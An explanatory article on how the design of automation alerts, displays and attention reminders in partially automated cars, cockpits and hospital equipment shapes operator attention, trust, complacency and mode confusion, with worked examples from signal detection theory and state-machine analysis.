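# How the design of automation alerts and displays affects operator attention and disengagement

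## What automated systems tell the people who supervise them

Automation means giving a machine work that a person used to do, such as steering a car or metering a drug into a vein. Usually a person, called the operator, still watches the machine and steps in when it fails or reaches its limits. Drivers, pilots, nurses and plant controllers can all be operators. They cannot see inside the machine, so they learn about it mostly from lights, sounds, vibrations and text that a designer chose in advance, and from how the car, aircraft or patient behaves.

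### From doing the work to watching it

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of how automation changes the operator's work. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to check that the automatic system works and to take over, or call someone, when it does not. Both are harder than they look. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Control-room staff who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense. An operator who has only sat beside a working machine lacks it, and has to take control when something has already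 gone wrong.

Bainbridge concluded that audible alarms would have to monitor for rare faults, which leaves open who would notice if an alarm failed.

When a car keeps its own lane and distance, the driver's job becomes watching for a stopped car that the sensors may miss. In a cockpit, a pilot enters a descent into the flight computer and then checks that the aircraft begins it. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) collected questions from airline pilots, including "What is it doing now?" They found that crews generally discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays. For instance, a crew might notice only when the aircraft flew past the point where its descent should have started. On a hospital ward, a nurse with four patients sets each infusion pump to deliver a drug at a fixed rate, leaves the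 room, and relies on the pump's alarm to sound if the line blocks. The ward example is only an illustration, but Woods and Sarter saw the same patterns in studies of physicians using computer-based equipment in critical care.

These jobs need different kinds of messages. A driver may have a second or two to act and no training on the system. Pilots have training and a colleague in the next seat. Nurses often can't see the display, so almost all the information has to reach them by sound.

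### Level 2 and Level 3

Most cars on sale with automated steering still need a driver who watches the road. The usual scale of driving automation, from the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver does everything else. According to the SAE International (2021) summary chart, the driver "must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but the chart requires the driver to take over when the feature requests it.

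A Level 2 driver therefore has to notice trouble whether or not a signal sounds, whereas a Level 3 driver has to notice the signal. A driver who confuses the two levels may assume that a Level 2 car is handling the situation because no signal has sounded.

A car's automation level does not depend on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, allows hands-free driving on mapped highways and is still Level 2. In Europe, the main rules for such cars are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The 2024 text requires a warning when the driver lets go of the wheel. In January 2026, however, UN delegates endorsed hands-off driving on motorways, according to the European Transport Safety Council's article *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), a proposal from April,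 would revise the monitoring and warning rules again.

Level 3 systems are scarce, so few car owners have ever had to answer a real takeover request from one. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, German law lets Level 3 users watch a film or read a book in slow traffic, at up to 60 or 95 km/h, but BMW has dropped the feature from its revised 7 Series and Mercedes had already backed away from it in the new S-Class. Mercedes also shelved its American version, which Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* describes as the only one of its kind there. General Motors plans an eyes-off system for an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has started tests in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3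 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

### The messages and the choices behind them

A status display continuously shows what the automation is doing. The designer decides where it sits, how large it is, whether it uses a symbol or words, and whether a change of mode also makes a sound. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how BlueCruise 1.0, the software in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, used one instrument-panel icon for its hands-free mode and another for the mode that requires hands on the wheel. UNECE's regulation also distinguishes "active" from "stand-by", in which the driver has turned the system on but it is neither steering nor controlling speed. A status display does not interrupt operators, so it informs only those who look at it.

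The hardest choice in designing alarms is the threshold, or how sure the system must be of a hazard or fault before an alarm sounds. On the 2022 Mach-E, radar data alone could trigger the collision warning, a visual display with a chime, if the object was moving. Automatic emergency braking needed both radar and camera data. Ford also set the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or an overpass for a car and cause unnecessary braking. A lower threshold catches more hazards but produces more false alarms, which affect whether people believe later alarms.

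An attention reminder concerns the operator's own state. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* describes it as a safeguard meant to regain an inattentive driver's attention quickly, starting with alerts and, in some cars, escalating to brake pulses or a gradual stop. In Ford's BlueCruise 1.0, the sequence began after the driver had looked away from the road for 5 seconds. A driver looking at the instrument panel got a visual alert there, followed by a chime 3 seconds later if the alert had no effect, while a driver looking elsewhere got both at once. Continuous sound and vibration came next, and finally the car braked to 10 km/h or a complete stop. But looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds reset the 5-second timer. BlueCruise 1.0 was the newest software for the car in early 2024. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that Ford's new vehicles also respond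 when short glances away from the road add up.

UNECE's regulation sets maximum times for the same kind of escalation. At more than 10 km/h, a driver who looks away must get a request to look back within 5 seconds, a stronger request with sound or vibration within 8, and an instruction to take direct control within 13. The car must begin an emergency stop within 18 seconds. If it takes the full 18 seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels 550 metres before it starts to stop. If a driver persistently ignores the warnings, the system must stay off until the next engine start, after more than one such stop at the latest.

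The response an attention check requires matters as much as its timing. Plant managers once made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a hand on the steering wheel may not show that a driver is paying attention.

Lead time matters most in a takeover request, the signal that a human must resume control. Someone who was reading needs enough time to understand what is happening, and the designer must also decide what the car does if nobody responds. An instruction such as "Take the wheel" is also clearer than "System limit reached", which leaves the driver to work out what to do.

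The product's name and manual reach the operator before any icon or chime does, and they shape what those signals seem to mean. UNECE bars manufacturers from describing a system in ways that mislead customers about its limits or level of automation, but concedes that no regulation can guarantee that anyone reads or understands the material. Omissions matter too. The Mach-E manual told owners to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but it did not specifically state that cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph.

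Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021) warn that designers who adopt only some of these measures may make driver disengagement more dangerous. Their paper, *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, is a set of recommendations for Level 2 cars.

### How supervision fails

Disengagement is the withdrawal of an operator's eyes, hands or thoughts from the supervised task. These can happen separately. A driver with both hands on the wheel may be reading a text message, and a driver watching the road may be planning dinner. Cameras can detect averted eyes and sensors can detect absent hands, but UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is thinking about the road. The NTSB distinguishes unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering when there is too little to attend to, from deliberate misuse, such as watching videos. A chime may well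 be much more effective at regaining the attention of a driver whose mind has wandered than of one who has chosen to watch a film.

The term "disengagement" is ambiguous because engineers also use "disengage" for automation that turns off. Both senses appear in the NTSB's report. It is clearer to use "disengagement" only for people and to call the machine's event a "switch-off", since either can happen without the other. UNECE defines driver disengagement differently, as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to drive safely or intervene. Under that definition, a daydreaming driver whom the camera classes as attentive is not disengaged.

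Automation complacency is the behaviour of monitoring a system less than the task requires because it has usually worked. Excessive trust is the belief that the system can do more than it can. The two often occur together. UNECE's regulation describes how trust leads to less monitoring, with drivers trusting a system more the better it performs and supervising it less closely over time. However, a driver who fully understands the system's limits may still stop monitoring it because they are bored.

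In mode confusion, the operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Woods and Sarter found that the risk is greatest when a system acts without a new command and gives weak feedback, and its users have gaps in their understanding of it. In habituation, people respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, as when a nurse hears the same harmless pump alarm for the thirtieth time in a shift.

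### A drive in which the steering help stops

In a hypothetical example, a Level 2 car is travelling on a motorway at 110 km/h, with cruise control holding the speed and lane centring steering. The driver's hands are in their lap, which this car allows, and they are glancing between the road and the navigation map. Road crews have resurfaced a short stretch but not yet repainted the lines, so the camera loses the markings and lane centring switches off. It stays off after the lines return until the driver presses a button, but cruise control keeps running. The car has dropped from Level 2 to Level 1, but the ride feels the same because the road is straight.

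Twenty seconds later, the road bends gently, with a radius of 1,000 metres. A car that keeps going straight departs from the curve of its lane by roughly d²/2R, where d is the distance travelled into the bend and R is the radius. With 0.85 metres between the tyre and the line, the car reaches the line after about 41 metres, or 1.3 seconds.

Suppose the only alert was a green steering-wheel icon turning grey. A driver who didn't see the change, or didn't remember what grey means, would find out only at the bend, with little more than a second to act. A chime with the words "Steering assistance off" would have given the driver the full 20 seconds, even while looking at the map. But if the same chime also marks every change of speed limit, the driver must look down to find out what it meant, and may stop looking if the markings on this road come and go ten times an hour. Because this driver's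 hands are off the wheel, a vibration alert would have to come through the seat.

An attention reminder could make matters worse, because the driver might look up from the map, see the car in the middle of a straight lane and conclude that everything is working. A lane-departure alarm would correctly warn of the danger, but only as the tyre neared the line. If the system instructed the driver to take the wheel while the markings were fading and the car was still steering, the driver would know that the mode was about to change and what to do about it.

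UNECE's regulation requires a system to notify the driver immediately when it detects that it has passed one of its limits, and in advance when it detects that it is approaching one. These messages can generally be visual, audible or tactile, depending on the circumstances, so a manufacturer might argue that the grey icon complies. But if a front tyre unintentionally starts to cross the lane line at a system limit, the car must keep helping with the steering as far as it can and give a visual warning together with sound or vibration.

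The driver may also have caused the switch-off by steering. Some systems switch off whenever the driver steers, while Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on through adjustments within the lane, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. A driver who nudges the wheel to give a lorry more room may switch the system off without meaning to, and then has no particular reason to check an icon.

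### What each kind of evidence can answer

Many steps separate an icon on a display from a crash, and researchers study them with different methods. Theories of attention and trust predict when people will look at a display or believe an alarm. Before a system is built, researchers can use formal analysis, writing out every mode and every transition between modes, to find where the design could confuse operators. They need experiments to learn how often real operators make mistakes there. Experimenters in laboratories and simulators can isolate a message's effect by randomly assigning people to different messages, but they usually do so in short sessions with volunteers who know they are being watched. Both these experiments and observational studies of ordinary driving depend on measures such as eye tracking, which records where people look but not what they take in.

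Cameras in private cars and alarm logs from hospitals and control rooms cover weeks or months of normal use, long enough for habits to form. But these records make it hard to compare systems, because people who use different systems also differ in other ways. Surveys can show what users believe a system does and whether its name misled them. Accident investigators can reconstruct a single failure almost second by second, but they do not see the many trips on which the same design did no harm. Crash statistics can show whether harm became more or less common, but only if it is also known how far and on what roads people drove with the system on. Product tests show whether a reminder comes on time under set conditions, but not whether it holds a driver's attention on an ordinary commute.

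## Theory of alarms, trust and attention

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, describes any detector that must decide from noisy evidence whether something is present. A car's collision warning, for example, turns its sensor readings into something like a hazard score at each check and sounds if the score passes a threshold. If there is a hazard, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is none, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of hazards that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of checks without a hazard that do.

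The scores for dangerous and safe moments overlap, so a lower threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and a higher one lowers both. Only better sensors or software can move the two sets of scores apart. The usual measure of that separation is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores in standard deviations. If both sets follow normal curves with the same spread, a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 3.3.

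### How many alarms are true

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on how common hazards are as well as on the detector, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

share of alarms that are true = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of checks at which a hazard is present, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real hazard, with the 95% and 5% rates above. In 100,000 checks, the system catches 95 of the 100 hazards. It also sounds on 5% of the 99,900 safe checks, producing 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are true. If the system checks once a minute, the operator hears about three false alarms an hour and waits more than 17 hours, on average, for a true one.

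For half the alarms to be true, false alarms and hits must be equally common, so f must equal hp/(1 − p). That is 0.095%, or one false alarm in about 1,050 safe checks, 53 times lower than before. Raising the threshold can achieve this, but it also lowers the hit rate. With the same normal curves, the system misses about half of all hazards when half its alarms are true. To keep the 95% hit rate, engineers would have to raise d′ from 3.3 to about 4.75.

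The original threshold may still be sensible. If only misses and false alarms do harm, it minimises the expected harm when a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, while the stricter threshold does so when a miss is only about 4.5 times as bad. A collision is much more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so designers have a good reason to accept many false alarms.

But this calculation ignores how each false alarm affects operators' responses to later ones. If operators stop responding to some alarms, the detector's hit rate overstates how many hazards they deal with. Operators who respond to 40% of the alarms from a detector that catches 95% of hazards act on 38% of the hazards, while those who respond to 90% of the alarms from a detector that catches only 50% act on 45%.

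### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not checking for oneself while it is silent. A pilot with a warning light for carburettor ice complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the light by not checking for ice while it is off.

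Whether operators should comply with alarms depends on what share of the alarms are true, and whether they should rely on the system's silence depends on how often a hazard is present while it is silent. The table shows variations on the example above, all with one hazard per 1,000 checks.

| System | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true | Hazard present during silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
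| Original | 95% | 5% | 1.9% | 1 check in 19,000 |
| Twice the misses | 90% | 5% | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |
| Twice the false alarms | 95% | 10% | 0.9% | 1 in 18,000 |
| Higher threshold | 50% | 0.05% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Better sensor | 95% | 0.095% | 50% | 1 in 20,000 |

Doubling the misses doubles the risk during silence but hardly changes the share of alarms that are true. Doubling the false alarms halves that share and leaves silence almost as safe as before. An operator who responds sensibly to these odds should therefore comply less as false alarms increase and rely less as misses increase. With the higher threshold, the operator should take each alarm seriously but also check more often between alarms.

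Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on the consequences as well as the odds that it is true. When 1.9% of alarms are true, acting on one is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent is more than about 54 times the loss caused by acting. Glancing at the road easily meets that condition, but shutting down a chemical plant may not. A controller who investigates an alarm before obeying it may therefore be weighing the odds correctly. Meyer calls such considerations normative and lists features of the task and the operator as further influences.

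Real operators have no such table and have to learn the odds from experience. That experience is lopsided, because they notice every false alarm but may not notice a miss that leads to nothing. Someone who has heard fifty false alarms might also decide that the whole system is poor and stop relying on its silence. Laboratory experiments have tested whether compliance and reliance are as separate as the arithmetic suggests.

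### Watching for something that rarely happens

The person watching is also a detector, and gets worse with time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly one in six double jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

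Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work for the half-hour limit on effective monitoring and for the conclusion that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". That conclusion is stronger than Mackworth's result. His volunteers got worse, but they still caught most of the jumps on the dial after two hours. But those jumps came every few minutes, whereas a driver may go months without seeing the steering fail, so the experiment may well understate the problem.

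Signal detection theory offers two possible explanations for the vigilance decrement. Watchers may become less able to tell a double jump from a single one, or they may become less willing to report a double jump because they have learned that it is rare. The second change is a reasonable adjustment of their reporting threshold to the odds. Alerts can help with either problem, but they need to make the signal clearer for watchers who have lost sensitivity and give those who have become less willing to report a reason to expect an event.

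Researchers also disagree about why attention fades. Some think monitoring is too dull to hold it, while others, including the psychologist Joel Warm, have argued that watching for rare events is hard mental work that wears people out. More frequent messages or an extra task might help a driver if the cause is boredom, but would add to the load if it is fatigue. Bainbridge discussed a common proposal to raise the number of signals artificially, and warned against faking automation failures because operators would stop trusting the automation.

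### Trust that matches the machine

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust the automation too much rely on it where it will fail, and people who trust it too little turn it off when it would have helped them.

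Trust also has to match what the automation can do in each situation. A driver may correctly believe that adaptive cruise control is excellent on average and still misjudge it at a critical moment. At high speeds, for instance, a driver of the 2022 Mach-E needed high trust in the cruise control when following moving traffic and none when a stationary vehicle lay ahead. Differences in capability should produce matching differences in trust, which Lee and See call resolution. They use specificity for trust that attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole.

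Operators' own experience is a poor basis for judging how far to trust an automated system. A driving system that fails on one trip in 100 has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trips without a failure, and a driver who has had 300 good trips will probably think the failure rate is much lower than one in 100. Those trips may also have included few of the situations in which the system fails. Distrust is even harder to correct through experience, because someone who has switched the system off no longer sees it working.

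Lee and See propose that people judge automation by its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what it was designed to do). A display can give drivers information about process that they would not get from a run of good trips. For example, if a car shows that it is losing the lane markings, the driver can trust it less for the next few hundred metres and more again afterwards. The aim is for trust to rise and fall with the automation's capability, so a display that only made drivers more confident could do harm.

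### Bainbridge and Norman on what goes wrong

Bainbridge attributed much of operators' inattention to the supervisor's job itself, and doubted that better displays could do much about it. A plant operator will not watch a screen showing the correct values for each stage of a chemical batch if the computer almost never fails. And a computer that can work out the correct values could also check the process against them. She therefore wanted alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", together with some analysis of what they mean, because a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people. Even then, the operator who has to deal with the problem is out of practice.

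The American cognitive scientist Donald Norman attributed the problems of automation to its failure to report what it is doing. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) compares a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. Neither captain is flying when an engine slowly loses power. The autopilot corrects for the loss without alerting the crew until it can correct no further. This happened in 1985 on a China Airlines 747, which then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. A first officer would probably have remarked early on that the aircraft needed more and more correction.

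Norman also describes a flight on which fuel was leaking from one wing. The autopilot held the aircraft level by turning the control wheel in full view of three crew members, but none of them noticed until the second officer reported an odd fuel reading. In an informal re-run in a Boeing 727 simulator, the second officer missed the turned wheel again, although he had read the accident report. Norman concludes that something or someone has to draw people's attention to information, even when it is in plain view.

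Norman's argument is weak because it relies on a hypothetical helpful first officer. In 1989 he was still only planning a formal experiment, and one of his own cases points the other way. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The first officer did not realise, because the captain hardly ever answered his callouts. Norman rightly uses the crash to show that feedback can fail without any automation, but it also shows that a human colleague doesn't guarantee feedback. When captains at United Airlines pretended to be incapacitated in a simulator, the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise the problem and correct the situation.

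Norman wanted automation to provide something like the ongoing conversation of a good crew, rather than more of the usual alarms, in which each instrument has a single threshold and its own buzzer. Programming an autopilot to report one known problem, such as a growing correction, would be easy. But he thought nobody yet knew how to make a machine detect anomalies in general, or report them without becoming a "back-seat driver".

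The two accounts overlap considerably. Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it, and she wanted systems that monitor for unusual changes and "fail obviously". Norman, in a later essay on automated cars, wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors learn to be complacent. The accounts differ on how much feedback can achieve when the automation is very reliable.

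Researchers could test Norman's and Bainbridge's accounts in a Level 2 car with a display that shows how well the system detects lane markings. If Norman is right, drivers with the display should notice trouble earlier than drivers who get only a chime when the steering stops. Bainbridge's account suggests that they would look at the display less and less over months without trouble. A chime would still get their attention, but it would not restore their driving practice or their awareness of the traffic. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to vary feedback and reliability independently and follow drivers for weeks.

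*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) reports an older finding by Wickens and Kessel that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. This seems to favour Bainbridge's view, but it could also support Norman's, because controlling by hand gives a person constant feedback.

Both causes probably operate in cockpits. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force research paper, reports that pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved from a general scan of the instruments to checking particular indications to confirm what they expect. In some flight computers, changing the landing runway deletes the altitude restrictions entered for the descent. Pilots who do not expect the deletion often don't check for it, and the display does little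 to attract their attention. A more conspicuous message might well fix that case, because the computer makes the change and could signal it, but it would not help with faults that the computer fails to detect.

### The dispute over complacency

When an operator misses a failure of a system that has long worked well, investigators often blame complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that the word explains nothing. They say that it and similar terms replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, cannot be falsified, and are stretched to situations they were never meant to cover. For example, an investigator may say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, and then cite the missed warning as the evidence for complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study how people perform than infer uncertain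 states of mind.

In a later article, *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker makes the same complaint about a 2010 model by Parasuraman and Manzey. Dekker calls the model circular because it links complacency to biased attention and to a loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them).

Moray and Inagaki (2000) had objected on different grounds. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be a badly designed system (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). They also argued that looking less often at a reliable source can be right, because every look takes time from something else. A missed signal therefore does not prove that the operator was monitoring badly.

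A simple model shows how the best interval between glances at a display depends on how often failures occur. Suppose each glance takes effort g, failures occur at an average rate r, and each failure does harm k for every second it goes unnoticed, with effort and harm measured on the same scale. If an operator looks every T seconds, the effort of glancing averages g/T per second and the harm from late detection averages about rkT/2 per second. The total is lowest when T = √(2g/rk). If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval becomes 10 times longer, and so does the average delay before the operator notices a failure. An operator who follows this rule will look slow, and perhaps negligent, to an investigator who examines only one failure.

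The model assumes that operators know how often the system fails and how serious a failure is, and the best strategy depends on the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best strategy for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and finds that it is the same however reliable the automation is. By that standard, people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently in data from an earlier experiment. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Whether operators count as complacent therefore depends on the benchmark, and reasonable benchmarks can differ even on whether reliability should affect monitoring.

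Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended three concepts against the critics: situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They cite many experiments that measured these through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, and argue that the concepts are falsifiable and distinct from performance. This is a good answer for trust, because a researcher can measure drivers' trust on Monday, use it to predict how often they will look at the road on Tuesday, and find that the prediction was wrong. Complacency is not one of the three concepts, so it needs a separate defence.

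*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) defines complacency as sub-optimal monitoring of automation. It provides a questionnaire to measure a person's general tendency towards complacency, which it treats as similar to trust but distinct from it. Scores collected beforehand would avoid a circular explanation if they predicted who later monitors too little. Researchers would still need to define optimal monitoring.

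The criticism has since broadened. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating people as unreliable components whose variability designers should remove, and argue that systems mostly work because people adapt to gaps in the design. They cite a study of new patient monitors in operating theatres. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, staff had to set up what they came to call the "normal" screen before every procedure. This meant labelling and zeroing each sensor, assigning it to a particular window and bringing up that window.

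## Finding mode confusion by analysing the design

Mode confusion depends partly on how a machine's modes, controls and displays fit together, which an analyst can examine on paper before anyone has used the machine. Trust and complacency are states of the operator's mind, so nobody can inspect them directly.

### Designs that invite confusion

In a mode error, which Norman described in a 1981 classification of everyday slips, a person does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Often the same control has different effects in different modes. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone playing a video tape gets a phone call and presses mute, but nothing happens, because the remote is still in video mode and mute works only in television mode. The remote has no display and its buttons spring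 back, so the user has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

Operators can also lose track of the mode when the automation changes it without a command, because of earlier inputs, its own logic and what its sensors detect. Woods and Sarter call this an indirect mode change. The operator may then take an action that suits only the old mode or omit one that the new mode requires. In a 1995 paper, Sarter and Woods called these errors of commission and errors of omission. Omission is the bigger worry in a partly automated car, because a driver who thinks the car is steering has no reason to steer.

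Two modes may also look the same. Degani once set a car's cruise control at 40 mph on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about 10 miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and the car had no light to show it. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting to coast slowly into a bend at a busy intersection. When the car slowed to just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which was empty at the time.

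Andre and Degani drew this system as five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. The only change between levels that happens without some action by the driver at that moment is the return to automatic control when the speed falls to the set speed. The switches sit in the same position whether the driver has only turned the system on or is overriding it with the accelerator. So even a driver who fully understands the system can't tell from the controls whether the car will keep slowing or hold 40 mph. The only clue is the driver's memory of pressing a button 10 miles earlier. The incident is a single anecdote, but the ambiguity comes from the design, so every driver of that car would face it.

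### Running two models side by side

A state machine lists the states something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed writing one state machine for the automation and another for what the operator believes about it. A computer then runs both through every possible sequence of events. If they ever differ in an important way, the computer prints the events that led to the difference. Engineers already used this kind of exhaustive search, called model checking, on hardware and communication protocols.

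Rushby's test case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain, cleared to climb to 5,000 feet, set that altitude, which armed a function called altitude capture that would level the aircraft there. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and because capture was disarmed, the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened. The only sign of the problem was that one display window had gone blank. Nobody could have read that window and stopped the adjustment in a tenth of a second, but a more noticeable signal might have prompted an earlier correction.

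Rushby modelled the autopilot using only its four climb and level-off modes and whether capture was armed. The model left out exact altitudes and speeds because "near the target" and "at the target" are enough to trigger the mode changes. In the pilot's simpler model, capture stays on once armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. Rushby then specified that the pilot should expect the aircraft to level off whenever the autopilot is set to do so, and only then. A search for mismatches took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer and found the same sequence of events that had surprised the captain.

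Leveson and Palmer, who had already found this fault by hand, proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change and searched again, he found that pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed capture, which the pilot's model did not predict. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this, though they had warned that their repair might have side effects. Rushby corrected it and then found that a second press of the capture button during levelling-off disarmed capture, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. After he made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, the search covered all seven reachable states without finding a disagreement.

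Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot, so the final result is not evidence that the real aircraft would be safe with these changes. But the analysis shows that a repair can easily create a new surprise, and that designers can check for one with little effort.

The same method can include displays. Rushby added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about whether capture was armed could become wrong at any moment, and the search found many errors. He then added a light that was on exactly when capture was armed. As long as the pilot checked the light before every action, each action had the effect the pilot expected.

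Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a similar comparison that emphasizes the display more. They asked whether someone who knows what the manual teaches and sees only the display can always tell which mode the machine is in and predict what the next button press will do. Rushby cites their work on an autopilot then in service, which found that such a person could not always do both.

### A cruise and lane-centring system with four states

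Suppose a Level 2 car has a cruise button, a lane button and a lane icon. Pressing the cruise button switches the system from Off to Cruise, and braking switches it from any state to Off. The instrument panel shows the set speed whenever cruise control is on. The table gives the remaining rules.

| State | Who steers | Driver presses lane button | Lane lines vanish | Lane lines return | Lane icon |
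|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | No effect | No effect | No effect | Dark |
| Cruise | Driver | To Steering | No effect | No effect | Dark |
| Steering | Car | To Cruise | To Waiting | No effect | Green |
| Waiting | Driver | To Cruise | No effect | To Steering | Green |

In Waiting mode, the car holds its speed but does not steer, because the camera can't see the lane lines. The designer left the icon green because the driver has asked for lane centring and not cancelled it.

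The driver's model has only three states: Off, Cruise and Steering. This driver thinks the lane button turns the steering on and that the steering stays on until they press the button again or brake. The two models must match on who is steering.

The car and the driver's model of it both start in Off. When the driver presses the cruise button, both move to Cruise, and when the driver presses the lane button, both move to Steering. If the lane lines then disappear, the car moves to Waiting but the driver's model stays in Steering, so nobody is steering the car. Of the four reachable combinations of car state and driver belief, this is the only one in which the two disagree. The mismatch tends to go unnoticed, because the car and the model agree again if the lines return before the car has drifted far. That could happen dozens of times on straight roads before it happens on a bend.

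Turning the icon off in Waiting, as a repair, would create another problem because Waiting would then look exactly like Cruise. The lane button turns steering on in Cruise but cancels the driver's request in Waiting. A driver in Waiting who sees a dark icon and wants help with steering might therefore press the button and cancel the request they had already made.

An amber icon used only in Waiting removes both problems. The driver has to learn a fourth state, in which they must steer until the lines return and can press the lane button to cancel the request. If they read the icon as soon as it changes, the two models match in every state.

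That condition is stricter than the one Rushby set for the pilot, who had to check the light only before acting. When the car is in Waiting, a driver who believes it is steering isn't about to press a button, so if they check the amber icon only before pressing one, the original disagreement remains.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays also show what conditions will make the system switch modes. In this car, that condition is the fading of the lane lines.

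### Starting from the accident instead

Many traditional safety analyses start with a part that fails. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also covers accidents in which every part works as designed, as in the invented car. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next, for each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, perform it, perform it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe case could arise.

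For the invented car, one unsafe action is that the driver does not steer while the system is in Waiting. An analyst would then look for reasons. The icon may still be green, which is the fault that the state-machine search found. But the icon might also be amber and hidden behind the steering wheel, or the manual might not explain what amber means. The driver might also be waiting for a chime because their previous car sounded one whenever its steering help stopped. STPA gives analysts a reason to consider all of these causes, but it does not guarantee that they will think of them. A model checker covers every sequence of events that is possible in the model it is given, but it cannot find causes that the model leaves out.

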